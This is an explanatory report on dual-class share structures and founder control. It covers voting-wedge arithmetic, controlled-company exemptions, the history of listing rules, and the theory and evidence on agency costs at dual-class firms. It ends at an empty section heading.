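# Dual-class shares, founder control and the evidence on misconduct at controlled companies

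## Shares with unequal votes and how common they are

A company has dual-class shares when its common stock comes in two or more classes with different numbers of votes per share. Founders, families or parent companies usually keep the super-voting shares, which often carry ten votes each, and the public buys shares with one vote or none. The insiders can then decide who runs the company while owning a modest part of it. Alphabet, Meta, Palantir and Berkshire Hathaway all have more than one class of stock, according to Reuters' *Explainer-From Meta to SpaceX* (2026). SpaceX joined them in June 2026 with an initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public). Adams and Ferreira (2026) describe it as the largest IPO on record in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*.

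Supporters argue that founders with a long-term plan need protection from short-term market pressure. Critics reply that a leader who cannot be voted out is accountable to no one. Much of the research is about whether outside shareholders lose money. Such losses are distinct from misconduct, meaning breaches of law or duty such as fraud, because a founder can waste shareholders' money legally or increase their profits by breaking the law. Both are also distinct from the use of a company's power against people who own no part of it.

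### From shares to the chief executive

An ordinary share gives its holder cash-flow rights, meaning a claim on a fraction of the company's profits and value, and a vote on a few decisions. In Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, shareholders vote on the election of directors, changes to the charter or bylaws, mergers, the sale of substantially all the assets, and dissolution (Crowe, *Misalignment Under the Radar*, Council of Institutional Investors). The board of directors decides nearly everything else, including who becomes chief executive.

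Shareholders cannot dismiss a chief executive themselves. They can elect directors who will, or sell their shares to a bidder who buys enough votes to install a new board. A holder with more than half the votes is a controller and can block both, because no rival slate of directors can win and no bidder can get a majority without that holder's consent. A controlling founder's board may still have the legal power to dismiss the founder as chief executive, but its members know that the founder can decline to re-elect them.

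### How little equity a majority takes

Suppose a holder owns a fraction s of all the shares in a company, each of those shares carries k votes, and every other share carries one. Per share outstanding, the holder casts ks votes and everyone else together casts 1 − s. The holder's part of the total is

ks / (ks + 1 − s)

If a shareholder owns a fraction s of the equity in shares with k votes each, and all other shares have one vote, the shareholder has a majority of the votes when ks > 1 − s, or s > 1/(k + 1). The shareholder therefore needs more than half the equity with one vote per share, more than 1/11 (9.1%) with ten, and more than 1/21 (4.8%) with twenty.

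The wedge is the gap between an investor's share of the votes and their share of the cash-flow rights. Researchers measure it as a difference or a ratio. In a hypothetical company with 100 million shares, the founder owns 15 million with ten votes each, and the public owns 85 million with one vote each. The founder holds 150 million of the 235 million votes, or 63.8%, with 15% of the equity. The wedge is therefore 48.8 percentage points, or 4.26 as a ratio.

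The choice of measure matters once the founder starts to sell. Super-voting shares generally turn into ordinary ones on sale, so the founder's part of both votes and equity shrinks, but at different speeds:

| Founder's equity (ten votes a share) | Founder's votes | Wedge as difference | Wedge as ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 87.0% | 47.0 points | 2.17 |
| 24% | 75.9% | 51.9 points | 3.16 |
| 15% | 63.8% | 48.8 points | 4.26 |
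| 10% | 52.6% | 42.6 points | 5.26 |
| 5% | 34.5% | 29.5 points | 6.90 |

As a founder's equity stake falls, the difference between their voting rights and cash-flow rights peaks at a stake of about 24% and then declines, while the ratio of votes to cash-flow rights keeps rising. Researchers using different measures could therefore rank the same companies in opposite orders. Adams and Ferreira report that Gompers, Ishii and Metrick subtracted cash-flow rights from votes in their much-cited work on dual-class companies, whereas Masulis, Wang and Xie divided one by the other.

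The wedge, a holder's share of the votes minus its share of the equity, depends on whose holdings are counted. Earlier studies mostly added up the holdings of directors and officers. Aggarwal, Eldar and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs*, instead calculated a wedge for each kind of holder, and the results can differ in sign. At Weider Nutrition, which listed in 1997, a parent company held more than 98% of the votes and had a wedge of 31 points. The directors and officers held none of the super-voting stock, so the older method would have given a wedge of −3.4 points and missed the parent's control.

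The arithmetic above also assumes that one person owns every super-voting share. If 15 million of the public's 85 million shares were instead ten-vote shares held by the invented company's co-founders, the founder's part of the vote would drop to 40.5%. Dispersed holdings of this kind are common. In *Bucking the Trend*, Field and Lowry (2022) collected ownership figures from the prospectuses of US companies that went public between 1988 and 2017. In slides from the same project, they report that the chief executive had less than half the votes in 80% of the dual-class IPOs, and less than a tenth in 59%. Directors and officers together had less than half in 49%.

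### Non-voting shares and sunset provisions

Some companies add a class with no votes. The Congressional Research Service's *Dual Class Stock* describes structures that combine many-vote, one-vote and no-vote classes. Non-voting shares remove the 9.1% floor. If the invented company issued 100 million of them to pay for acquisitions, the founder's equity would fall from 15% to 7.5%, but the founder would still hold 63.8% of the votes. Solomon points out in *The Importance of Inferior Voting Rights in Dual-Class Firms* that certain disclosure rules and governance standards also cease to apply when the public holds only non-voting stock.

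Insiders can also get control without a second class of shares. Crowe notes that a share in the dating company Bumble carries ten votes if certain named holders own it and one vote if anyone else does. A few companies, including Aflac, give extra votes to shares that the same owner has kept for a set period. Contracts can have a similar effect. Crowe cites a sample of 2,100 IPOs between 2000 and 2020, in which 24% of the companies had agreements that gave particular shareholders the right to appoint directors or veto some decisions. Counts of dual-class companies therefore miss part of the control that insiders hold.

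A sunset provision ends unequal voting by converting super-voting shares into ordinary ones. A time-based sunset does this on a fixed schedule, for instance five years after the IPO. An event-based sunset does it when a specified event occurs. An ownership sunset applies when the controller's economic stake falls below a stated level, and a transfer sunset applies when the super-voting shares are sold to an outsider. Some charters also name the founder's death or departure as a trigger. A controller can usually avoid an ownership or transfer sunset by not selling, but a time-based sunset takes effect regardless. Adams and Ferreira cite work by Kim and Michaely in which two-thirds of dual-class companies had some sunset, mostly of the ownership or transfer type, and only 15% of those that listed between 1994 and 2015 had moved to a single class by the end of the sample. Aggarwal and colleagues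 found that time-based and ownership sunsets were less common at founder-controlled companies than at other dual-class ones.

### What a controlled company may skip

The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, meaning directors with no other material tie to the company, but they exempt controlled companies. The NYSE (2026) defines these as listed companies in which an individual, a group or another company holds more than 50% of the voting power for the election of directors. A controlled company does not need an independent board majority or independent nominating and compensation committees if it discloses that it uses the exemption. Nasdaq sets the same threshold, and Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook* lists similar exemptions for Nasdaq companies. A controlling founder may therefore sit on the committee that sets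 the founder's own pay.

Controlled companies must still have an audit committee of at least three members, all independent, which hires and dismisses the outside auditor, according to Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026). Directors must also meet regularly without management. These requirements give outsiders some view of the accounts, though the controller's votes elect the audit committee's members and the rest of the board. When a company is no longer controlled, the NYSE gives it a year to form a board with an independent majority and fully independent committees.

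The exemption depends on votes, not the number of share classes, so a single-class company with a 51% owner qualifies and a dual-class company whose founder has 45% of the votes does not. Researchers often use a lower threshold for control than the exchanges do. Aggarwal and colleagues treated Reid Hoffman, who had 39.4% of the votes, as the controller of LinkedIn at its 2011 IPO because the next largest holder had 17.8%.

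### A century of bans and exceptions

Non-voting common stock first appeared in the United States in 1898, when the International Silver Company authorized 20 million shares, 11 million of them without votes. The practice spread in the 1920s. The Congressional Research Service reports that holders of 1.7% of the common stock of Dodge Brothers, the car maker, had complete voting control. Academics including William Ripley and Adolf Berle attacked such shares, and in 1926 the New York Stock Exchange refused to list non-voting common stock. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 1940 rule formalized the policy and limited superior-voting stock to 18.5% of a company's common shares. The exchange made exceptions, notably for Ford in 1956.

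The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) stopped enforcing its ban on unequal votes during the hostile takeovers of the 1980s. Managers who feared a bid gave every shareholder a new class of ten-vote stock as a dividend. Holders had to convert the new shares to one-vote stock before selling them, so ordinary trading gradually reduced the public's share of the votes and increased that of the managers, who had invested nothing more. Several NYSE-listed companies adopted unequal votes in 1984, and the exchange suspended enforcement of its rule. According to a speaker at a hearing of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal market regulator (SEC 1986), the NYSE was then the only US market with a one-share, one-vote requirement. Companies that disliked the rule could list elsewhere. In 1986 the exchange proposed replacing the ban with a set of approval requirements (NYSE 1986).

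The SEC adopted its own rule in 1988, but the courts struck it down. In 1994 the exchanges adopted the policy that still applies. A company may go public with several classes of stock, but once listed it may not reduce existing shareholders' voting rights. Companies therefore have to decide on unequal votes by the time of the IPO. Aggarwal and colleagues examined the charters of 56 large start-ups and found that about 80% had created their dual-class structure during the IPO negotiations. Google's listing in 2004 brought the structure to large technology companies, and Facebook, Snap and many others followed.

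### How common dual-class listings have become

Adams and Ferreira made the fullest recent count, using a database of US IPOs between 2000 and 2025. They excluded investment funds, property trusts, companies with certain tax-driven partnership structures, very low-priced stocks, and special-purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), which list with no business and look for one to buy. Of the remaining 3,290 operating companies, about 10% of those that listed in 2000 had dual-class shares, compared with about 35% of those that listed in 2025. The proportion stayed low through the 2000s, began to climb around 2010, and came close to 40% in 2020 and 2021, then dipped modestly before recovering by 2025.

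| Share of listings with dual-class shares | 2000–2012 | 2013–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,290 companies | 10.0% | 25.9% |
| Technology | 8.6% | 38.0% |
| Technology with venture capital | 5.3% | 38.8% |
| Other industries | 10.6% | 22.9% |
| All, weighted by market value | 32.3% | 48.1% |

The filters affect the level of the figure more than its trend. Including every IPO raises the 2013–2025 figure to 41.6%, largely because of the SPAC boom of 2020 and 2021. Weighting by market value also raises it, since dual-class companies tend to be large. From 2020 on, dual-class listings made up nearly all the market value of technology IPOs in most years.

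The link between dual-class shares and founders is just as recent. Among companies that listed between 2000 and 2012, a founder was chief executive at 39.7% of the dual-class companies and 38.1% of the rest. For 2013–2025 the figures are 49.6% and 37.7%, and the gap is widest in technology. Even so, most founder-led companies listed with one class of stock. Adams and Ferreira's data contain 774 of these, compared with 219 founder-led companies that had dual-class shares.

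New listings are also a poor guide to the whole market. Field and Lowry found that the proportion of established S&P 1500 companies with dual-class shares fell from 12% in the 1990s to 7% in 2017, even as it rose among newly listed companies. Railpen's *Undermining the Shareholder Voice* (2023) gives 7% for the broader Russell 3000 index in 2019, and Corporate Board Member's *In Defense Of Dual Class Shares* gives 244 companies, about 8% of that index, for 2024.

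*Dual Class Stock* (Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, 2023) traces a shift in the use of dual-class shares from family and media companies to technology start-ups. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick studied US dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002 and found that the best predictor of the structure was a person's name in the company's name, followed by membership of the media industry. Insiders held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the cash-flow rights, a far larger stake than the 9.1% needed for control with ten-vote stock. Much of the best-known research is based on these older companies, and a result about newspaper families in the 1990s may not hold for the founder of a software company.

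### Why founders get the votes

Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the rise in dual-class IPOs to founders' bargaining power. Their data cover 5,907 IPOs from 1994 to 2019, of which 607 were dual-class. Founder-controlled dual-class companies went from 3% of all IPOs in 1994–2006 to 19% in 2017–2019, while the share controlled by parent companies, private equity firms and others stayed roughly flat. The founders' average wedge, the gap between their share of the votes and their share of the equity, also widened, from 23.3 percentage points in 1994–2006 to 28.4 in 2007–2019.

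In a simple model, a founder values control of the company at A and its cash flows at B, and must sell a fraction v of the shares to raise money. In a private round the founder keeps (1 − v)(A + B). An IPO succeeds only with probability p, so if private and public investors price the company alike and every share has one vote, it is worth p(1 − v)(A + B) to the founder, which is never more than the private round. Super-voting shares change this comparison because they let the founder keep a larger fraction of A than of B. The vote formula given earlier, with s = 1 − v, gives the fraction of A. So when private investors have plenty of money and pay well, a founder who cares about control will list only with extra votes. In this model, a failed IPO is worth nothing and the value of control grows smoothly with votes. Both are strong simplifications, but the prediction is testable.

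The evidence fits this explanation fairly well. Founder control was more likely, and founders' wedges were larger, when venture funds in the industry had more uninvested money or had put more into late-stage companies in the year before. Control by parent companies or private equity firms showed no such increase, as expected, since those owners do not seek venture capital. Aggarwal and colleagues also studied the effect of cheap cloud computing, which arrived in 2006 and reduced the capital that software and web companies needed. Founder control then spread faster in the industries that benefited than in others. Other things also changed for software companies in those years, including the example set by Google, so the whole effect cannot be attributed to cheaper computing.

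Field and Lowry test two explanations for why founders want unequal votes. Under their optimal-governance hypothesis, the votes protect good long-term plans that managers cannot easily explain to outsiders. Under their agency hypothesis, insiders want entrenchment, meaning protection from removal however they perform, so that they can keep benefits of control that other shareholders do not share. Comparing share prices could not show which explanation was right, because companies that choose dual-class shares already differ from others. Field and Lowry instead studied the votes of mutual funds, which have money at stake and a duty to vote on directors. Funds were 6.7% less likely to support directors at newly listed dual-class companies. Their opposition was no weaker at young, research-heavy companies, where the case for protection is strongest, and it increased with an index of agency risk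 and with the wedge between insiders' voting power and their ownership stake.

Field and Lowry conclude that agency motives explain dual-class IPOs better. However, the votes measure what fund managers think of the structure rather than what founders intend. The index also counts having a founder as chief executive or chair as one of its four signs of risk, alongside long tenure, a combined chief executive and chair, and weak incentive pay in the industry. Their finding that dual-class listings grew most among companies with high scores therefore partly reflects the rise of founder-led listings. Carve-outs, in which a parent company sells part of a subsidiary, made up 22% of their dual-class IPOs. Of the carve-outs, 30% moved to a single class within five years, compared with 6% of the other IPOs, which looks more like a staged sale than entrenchment.

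The two accounts are compatible, since bargaining power explains how founders obtain control and agency motives would explain why they ask for it. Adams and Ferreira ask why so many founders with strong bargaining power take votes instead of a higher price for the shares, which neither account explains. Founders might want private benefits or believe they know something about the company's future that investors do not. The data on who lists with dual-class shares fit either motive.

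## How control without matching ownership changes a founder's incentives

A founder who holds most of the votes but little of the equity decides how the company spends its money, while other shareholders bear most of the cost of a bad decision. Economists use the term "agency costs" for the losses owners bear because the people who run the company pursue their own ends. The argument that super-voting shares raise these costs rests on a short piece of algebra. Defenders of dual-class shares reply that founders know things investors cannot see, and that they put less into a company when shareholders can dismiss them.

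### Choosing the worse project

In *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000) consider a choice between two projects, X and Y. A project's total value, V, is the sum of the cash flow it brings to all shareholders and the private benefits of control, B, which only the controller gets. A private benefit might be prestige or money, such as a generous contract for another business the controller owns. Project Y has the higher total value, but X gives the controller a larger private benefit.

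A controller with a fraction α of the equity gets that fraction of the cash flow, V − B, and all of B. The controller therefore chooses X when

α(V_X − B_X) + B_X > α(V_Y − B_Y) + B_Y

Let ΔB be the extra private benefit from X, or B_X − B_Y. Collecting terms gives (1 − α)ΔB > α(V_Y − V_X), and dividing by α gives

V_Y − V_X < ((1 − α)/α) × ΔB

The left side is the total value that the choice of X destroys. A sole owner has α = 1, which makes the right side zero, so a sole owner never picks the worse project. Anyone with less than the whole company gains from some bad projects, and the range of them widens as α falls. For an extra private benefit of $100 million, the limits are:

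| Controller's equity | (1 − α)/α | Largest loss of total value the controller would accept | Matching loss of cash flow to all shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | $100 million | $200 million |
| 42% | 1.38 | $138 million | $238 million |
| 10% | 9.00 | $900 million | $1 billion |
| 2% | 49.00 | $4.9 billion | $5 billion |

The figures in the last column are larger because the controller's extra $100 million offsets part of what shareholders lose. The controller breaks even at each limit. For example, a controller with a 2% stake bears $100 million of a $5 billion loss, which equals the extra $100 million.

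Some founders and founding families hold a much larger share of the votes than of the equity. Adams and Ferreira report that Elon Musk owned about 42% of SpaceX's cash-flow rights at its listing and had more than 80% of the votes. In *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019) report that the share structure of the games company Zynga let its founder, Mark Pincus, cast 63.5% of the votes with 10% of the equity. In early 2015, the Ford family owned 1.78% of Ford and had 40% of the votes.

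The distortion grows faster as the founder's stake shrinks, because α is in the denominator. A founder who goes from 50% to 49% will accept about 4 cents more of lost value for each dollar of private benefit. Going from 10% to 9% adds $1.11, and going from 2% to 1% adds $50, because that sale halves the founder's share of any loss. Bebchuk and colleagues give an example in which project X gives the controller extra private benefits equal to 3% of its value. A controller with half the equity chooses X unless the other project is worth at least 3% more. With a tenth of the equity, the threshold rises to 27%.

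The same algebra applies to decisions about the company's size. Suppose a business unit gives the controller a private benefit equal to 5% of the unit's total value, and a buyer offers cash that the company would pay out to all shareholders. A controller with half the equity refuses any price up to 5% above the unit's total value, and a controller with a tenth refuses any price up to 45% above it.

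### Small-minority controllers

Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that a dual-class controller with a small stake can't be removed and bears little of any loss. Hired chief executives often own very little of their companies too, but shareholders or a bidder can replace them. A majority owner of a company with one class of shares is safe from dismissal but bears most of any loss. Bebchuk and Kastiel use the term small-minority controller for someone who has secure control with less than 15% of the equity, and they consider the problem worse below 10% and worse still below 5%.

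Bebchuk and Kastiel read the governance documents of 122 controlled dual-class companies in the Russell 3000 index in 2017 to find out how much equity controllers could sell without losing control. More than 90% of the controllers could drop below 15% of the equity and keep control. Over 80% could drop below 10%, and more than 30% below 5%. Snap's two founders owned about 18% each after its 2017 IPO, and the charter let them go down to 1.4% each. Many controllers own far more than the minimum their company's rules allow.

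Some charters fix the controller's power regardless of how much equity the controller owns. A quarter of the 122 companies had such a provision. Ford's charter has one, which is why the family kept its influence as its equity fell from 12% in 1956. At the New York Times Company, the controlling family elects 70% of the directors with less than 11% of the equity. Controllers can also try to change the terms after listing. In 2016 Facebook adopted a plan to issue non-voting shares that would have cut the stake Mark Zuckerberg needed for a majority of the votes from 12.8% to about 4.3%. It dropped the plan in 2017 after shareholders sued.

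Bebchuk and Kastiel apply the inequality to six decisions:

- buying an asset from a business the controller owns
- sending an opportunity or a talented recruit to that business instead
- staying on as chief executive after a better candidate appears
- choosing a strategy that serves the controller's legacy or moves the world in a direction the controller favors
- making acquisitions for the sake of size
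- refusing a good offer for the company

Most of these decisions are lawful even when they are bad for shareholders, because courts defer to directors on strategy, acquisitions and the choice of chief executive. The agency argument applies to misconduct mainly in cases of self-dealing. But a founder with 2% of the equity has less to gain than a majority owner from law-breaking that raises the company's profits, such as cheating customers, because the founder gets only 2% of the extra profit.

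The weak point of the argument is the size of ΔB, which the algebra holds constant while α falls. Nobody can observe most private benefits, and the law, lenders and reputation all limit them. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that agency costs will rise as steeply as the formula implies only if nothing else constrains the controller. Investors who expect a founder to take $100 million will also pay less for the shares at the IPO, so the founder bears part of the cost in advance.

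A founder therefore has a reason to promise restraint, if investors will believe the promise. *Contracting about Private Benefits of Control* argues that some private benefits are efficient because they compensate a controller for monitoring managers and carrying out projects. The argument depends on the controller's ability to commit to taking no more than the efficient amount. If the controller cannot commit, some worthwhile companies never raise the money to start.

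### What founders may know that investors do not

The best-known defense of dual-class shares rests on what the legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani call idiosyncratic vision, a founder's belief in a plan whose value outsiders cannot check. Such a plan may lose money for years before it makes a profit. In those years shareholders cannot tell a good plan from a bad one, so they may dismiss the founder or sell to a bidder too soon. Goshen and Hamdani argue that secure control lets a talented founder carry out the plan, and that this benefits all shareholders. Chemmanur and Jiao (2012) formally model a version of this idea, and Adams and Ferreira cite the model for the point that someone with a good idea sometimes needs freedom to pursue it.

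Fisch and Davidoff Solomon set out the argument that founders with secure control may be more willing to list their companies, which lets ordinary savers invest in companies that would otherwise stay private. The legal scholar Dorothy Lund argues that many shareholders know too little to vote well, so non-voting stock can leave decisions to better-informed people.

Adams and Ferreira point out that visionaries can be mistaken, and that the same arrangements protect them whether or not they are right. A large equity stake does not solve this problem. The inequality describes a founder who knows that project Y is better but picks X for private reasons. A founder who sincerely overrates X will pick it as readily with 90% of the equity as with 2%, even though a larger stake means a larger personal loss. Only someone with the power to overrule or replace the founder can correct an honest mistake.

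Bebchuk and Kastiel reply that skill does not remove the conflict of interest. A skilled founder still makes more value-reducing choices as the stake shrinks, and at some point the losses outweigh the benefit of the skill. The vision argument can still hold when the founder's stake is large, since a founder who needs protection to pursue a plan does not need to be allowed to sell nearly all of the shares. A founder's private aims can also include a social mission that costs shareholders money. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon note that secure control can protect such a mission but can also give a founder more freedom to impose costs on the public. The inequality covers neither effect, because it includes only value to the controller and the other shareholders.

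### Effort when shareholders can dismiss the founder

A second defense is that control encourages founders to commit work to the company, whether or not they know more than other shareholders. Founders spend years on work they cannot take elsewhere. Once that work is done, shareholders may prefer to replace the founder with someone cheaper or more obedient. A founder who expects this will do less of the work. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one side makes an investment it cannot recover and the other side can then change the terms.

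*The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026) combines hold-up and agency costs in one model. At the start, the founder chooses between one class of shares and two, puts in effort x at a personal cost of ½κx², sells some shares, and keeps a fraction c of the company (αΛ in the paper). Effort determines the company's cash flow, which is xe^(gt) in year t and grows at a steady rate g. Outsiders cannot observe effort or write a contract for it.

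In each year that the founder stays, the founder diverts a fraction of the cash flow,

b(t) = φ(1 − e^(−τt))

where φ is the most the founder will ever take and τ is the speed of entrenchment. Diversion here includes perks, pet projects and the avoidance of unpleasant decisions as well as taking money. Each diverted dollar is worth γ to the founder, which is less than a dollar, so diversion is wasteful. Diversion starts at zero and grows because a long-serving founder becomes harder to challenge. With φ = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, for example, the founder takes about 2% of cash flow in year 1, 8% in year 5 and 13% in year 10, and approaches 20% in the long run.

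With a single class of shares, outside shareholders can dismiss the founder at any time and appoint a manager who diverts nothing and adds nothing. Because the founder's effort is already in the company, they gain from doing so at once. With dual-class shares they can never do so. Let D be the present value of the cash flow that one unit of effort produces, and L the present value of the part the founder will divert. The founder's best choice of effort is

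x = (cD + (γ − c)L)/κ

With one class of shares, L is zero, and the founder works only to raise the value of the retained stake. With two classes, the founder also works for future private benefits, which grow with the company. These benefits cost shareholders money, but they also lead the founder to work harder.

To see the two effects together, let the founder keep 20% of the company and value each diverted dollar at 50 cents, with φ and τ as above. Let investors discount future cash at 10% a year while cash flow grows at 5%. D is then 20 and L is 2.67, so effort is proportional to 4.0 with one class and 4.8 with two. Dual-class shares raise effort by 20%, permanently, while diversion builds up year by year:

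| Year | Cash flow the founder diverts | Value of dual-class shares compared with single-class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +4.0% |
| 1 | 1.9% | +3.2% |
| 5 | 7.9% | +0.9% |
| 10 | 12.6% | −1.1% |
| 20 | 17.3% | −2.9% |

The lines cross just before year 7. Kim and colleagues prove that such a crossing happens when φ is high enough for diversion to outweigh the extra effort eventually, but low enough that it does not do so from the start. But if the founder in this example kept 5% of the company instead of 20%, dual-class shares would more than double the founder's effort and would stay more valuable forever. Kim and colleagues illustrate the crossing with a founder who keeps 5%, but they set φ at 0.9, so the founder ends up diverting 90% of the cash flow.

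In Kim and colleagues' model, a smaller founder stake strengthens the case for dual-class shares, whereas Bebchuk and Kastiel conclude the opposite. The model produces this result because the stake affects the founder's effort but not the temptation to divert, which follows a set path whatever the founder owns. The inequality includes only that temptation and leaves out effort. If both mechanisms are at work, neither model alone captures the effect of a small stake.

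Dismissal also looks more attractive in the model than it usually is. The model's founder contributes only at the start, so shareholders who can dismiss the founder always do. Real founders keep contributing, and many stay in charge for years at companies with one class of shares. Severance pay or stock grants could also reward early work without permanent control. Kim and colleagues leave out such contracts because they argue that no pay scheme can specify everything a manager does.

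In the example above, a time-based sunset after ten years would cut the extra effort from 20% to about 4%, because the founder would get only a decade of private benefits. The shares would start 1.2% above those of a single-class company instead of 4.0%. After the sunset, however, they would be worth about 4% more, since shareholders would keep the results of the extra effort and the diversion would stop. In the model, a founder accepts dual-class shares at higher levels of diversion than outside shareholders would, because only the founder enjoys the private benefits.

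### Selling control without selling the equity

The arguments so far all assume that super-voting shares keep the founder in place. *Unbundling Ownership and Control* (Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner, 2015) shows in a model that separating votes from cash-flow rights can instead make it easier for control to change hands. The model has two shareholders, an insider who runs the company and an outsider who might run it better. Each knows their own ability but not the other's. Profit depends on the ability of whoever is in charge, and neither gets any private benefit from control.

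Suppose an insider owns 60% of a company and an outsider owns the other 40%. The company is worth 100 if the insider runs it and 120 if the outsider does. If control passes to the outsider without any trade in shares, the insider's stake rises in value from 60 to 72 and the outsider's from 40 to 48. Both therefore want the better manager in charge, and neither gains by lying about their own ability, because a lie that put the worse manager in charge would reduce the value of their own shares.

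If the outsider has to buy the insider's 60% to get control, any price between 60 and 72 would suit both. But only the insider knows the shares are worth 60 under the present management, and only the outsider knows they would be worth 72 under the new one. The insider has a reason to exaggerate how well the company is doing, and the outsider has a reason to play down the improvement. If both hold out, the sale can fail. Each side gains less from bluffing when fewer shares have to change hands with control.

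Ferreira and colleagues accept that a controller with no equity might loot the company, so they also consider a rule requiring whoever is in control to own a minimum stake. Some shares must then change hands when control does, and an efficient transfer of control can become impossible if the insider starts with too many shares. The best arrangement gives an outsider who wins control the smallest stake the rule allows and gives the departing insider a golden parachute (a payment for losing control) in both shares and cash.

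Later work extends the result to other kinds of sale. Adams and Ferreira (Ferreira also co-wrote the two-shareholder model) describe a paper by At, Burkart and Lee (2011) on public bids to many small shareholders. In that paper, non-voting stock helps because a bidder can win control with fewer shares, but it also helps bidders who would damage the company. Voss and Kulms (2022), in *Separating Ownership and Information*, likewise find that efficient trade in corporate control requires some separation of ownership from control.

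Whether this applies to founders depends on their private benefits from control. A founder who gets none will gladly hand control to someone who would run the company better. A founder who values being in charge at $100 million and owns 2% of the company will refuse a sale unless it raises the company's value by at least $5 billion. A bidder could in principle pay the founder extra for the votes, but Bebchuk and Kastiel note that courts have limited such side payments. The model is most convincing for a controller who cares mainly about money and will negotiate.

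### Predictions that data can test

The agency argument predicts that a company is worth less when its controller has a smaller stake, and that the loss grows faster as the stake gets very small. The best test compares controllers who already have a majority of the votes. Extra votes add nothing to their power, so differences in their equity mostly reflect differences in incentives. Share returns after the IPO are a poorer test because, if investors foresee the agency costs, they pay less at the start and then earn a normal return, even though the company is worth less than it could be.

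Kim and colleagues predict that young dual-class companies should be worth more than similar single-class ones, but that this premium should shrink and then reverse as the companies age. An unexpected switch to dual-class shares should therefore raise the share price at a young company and lower it at an old one. A unification, which converts all shares into a single class, should do the opposite. These effects should be strongest where the founder's work is of little use outside the company. Their tests on US companies broadly support these predictions.

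A premium that fades with age could also reflect which founders choose dual-class shares, rather than an effect of the shares themselves. Founders who become entrenched slowly have less need to reassure investors, so they may be the ones who choose this structure. Kim and colleagues show that the two explanations predict different behavior. Founders with dual-class shares should work harder and divert more company resources than other founders if the structure changes behavior, but do less of both if the pattern comes only from who chooses it. Researchers can use patents as a rough sign of effort, and the price gap between super-voting and ordinary shares as a sign of private benefits.

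The theories conflict on takeovers. Bebchuk and Kastiel expect a controller to resist a sale more strongly as their stake falls, whereas Ferreira and colleagues expect a sale to become easier. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study by Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka (2012) of American companies that switched to dual-class shares, in which takeovers became substantially more likely when insiders reduced their equity but kept their votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel cite Swedish evidence that companies controlled by families with a minority of the equity were about 50% less likely to be taken over than others. These findings can both be true because the Swedish comparison is between companies with and without a controlling family, while the American study holds insiders' votes constant and varies only their equity.

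## Pay, acquisitions and spending at dual-class companies

If the incentive argument is right, insiders with many votes and little equity should take more from their companies and spend shareholders' money worse. Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) looked for both effects in US data in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*. They examined how investors value a company's cash, what it pays its chief executive, how the stock market reacts to its acquisitions, and how much its capital spending (on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets) adds to shareholders' wealth. Their results remain the main direct evidence that a wider wedge between votes and equity raises agency costs.

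The sample comes from Gompers, Ishii and Metrick's list of dual-class companies and covers 503 companies between 1995 and 2003, with 2,440 firm-years (one company in one year). Directors and officers together held an average of 66.8% of the votes and 39.4% of the cash-flow rights. Masulis and colleagues measured the wedge between the two as a ratio, which had a mean of 2.2 and a median of 1.7. They got similar results when they measured it as a difference but published only those for the ratio.

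For each outcome they ran a regression, which estimates how the outcome varies with the ratio among companies that are similar in other measured ways, such as size and debt. They report most effects per standard deviation of the ratio, a measure of how widely it varies across companies.

### Four measures of agency costs

An extra dollar of company cash should be worth about a dollar to shareholders unless they expect insiders to waste some of it. Masulis and colleagues took the yearly return on each company's low-vote stock, subtracted its industry's return, and related the remainder to the change in the company's cash. The value of an extra dollar fell by about 8 cents for each standard deviation increase in the wedge, the ratio of insiders' voting rights to their cash-flow rights. Their coefficients imply that at a company with average cash, debt and wedge, the dollar was worth between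 66 and 79 cents, depending on how much the company paid out to shareholders, so the 8 cents is about a tenth of its value. This is statistically the weakest of the main results. A pattern this strong would turn up by chance about 7% of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5%.

The pay data cover 150 companies and 791 firm-years. Chief executives' total pay, including stock and options, rose by $1.05 million for each standard deviation increase in the ratio, at companies of similar size, risk and performance. This is a large effect, since average pay was $3.54 million and median pay was $1.68 million. The effect was about a quarter larger where the chief executive belonged to the controlling group, which fits the agency argument because a controller gains nothing from overpaying a hired manager.

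The measure for acquisitions is the return on the buyer's low-vote stock from two days before the announcement to two days after, minus the return expected from general market movements. It averaged +1.4% across 410 completed deals by 189 companies. With each standard deviation increase in the ratio, the return was 1.04 percentage points lower and a negative return was 6.3 percentage points more likely. A buyer whose ratio was one standard deviation above average would still gain about 0.3%, so the typical deal at a high-ratio company did not reduce the buyer's value.

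Managers sometimes abandon an acquisition when investors react badly to it. Among the quarter of deals with the worst reactions, the predicted chance of withdrawal was 9.3% for companies in the lowest quarter by ratio and 0.6% for those in the highest. The difference is large, but the sample contained only 24 withdrawn deals.

Masulis and colleagues used the same method as for cash to study capital spending in 1,164 firm-years when it rose by at least 5%. An extra dollar of spending added 27 cents less to shareholders' wealth for each standard-deviation increase in the ratio of insiders' votes to their equity. The coefficients imply that the dollar added about 77 cents when the ratio was 1 and 54 cents when it was 2.2, and that it reduced shareholders' wealth when the ratio was above about 5. A founder who owns all of a company's ten-vote shares reaches a ratio of 5 with about 11% of the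 equity. Few companies in the sample had ratios that high, so the threshold of 5 is an extrapolation.

A few companies with extreme ratios make the standard deviation large in these data. Moving from the 25th percentile to the 75th lowers the value of a dollar of cash by only about 4 cents, raises pay by about $0.8 million and lowers the return on acquisitions by just under one percentage point.

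High pay and poor acquisitions are usually lawful, so none of these results is evidence of misconduct, although Masulis and colleagues introduce their work as a search for "managerial malfeasance". Investors may discount the companies' cash partly to allow for theft, but they would also discount it if they expected only lawful waste.

### Checks on the results

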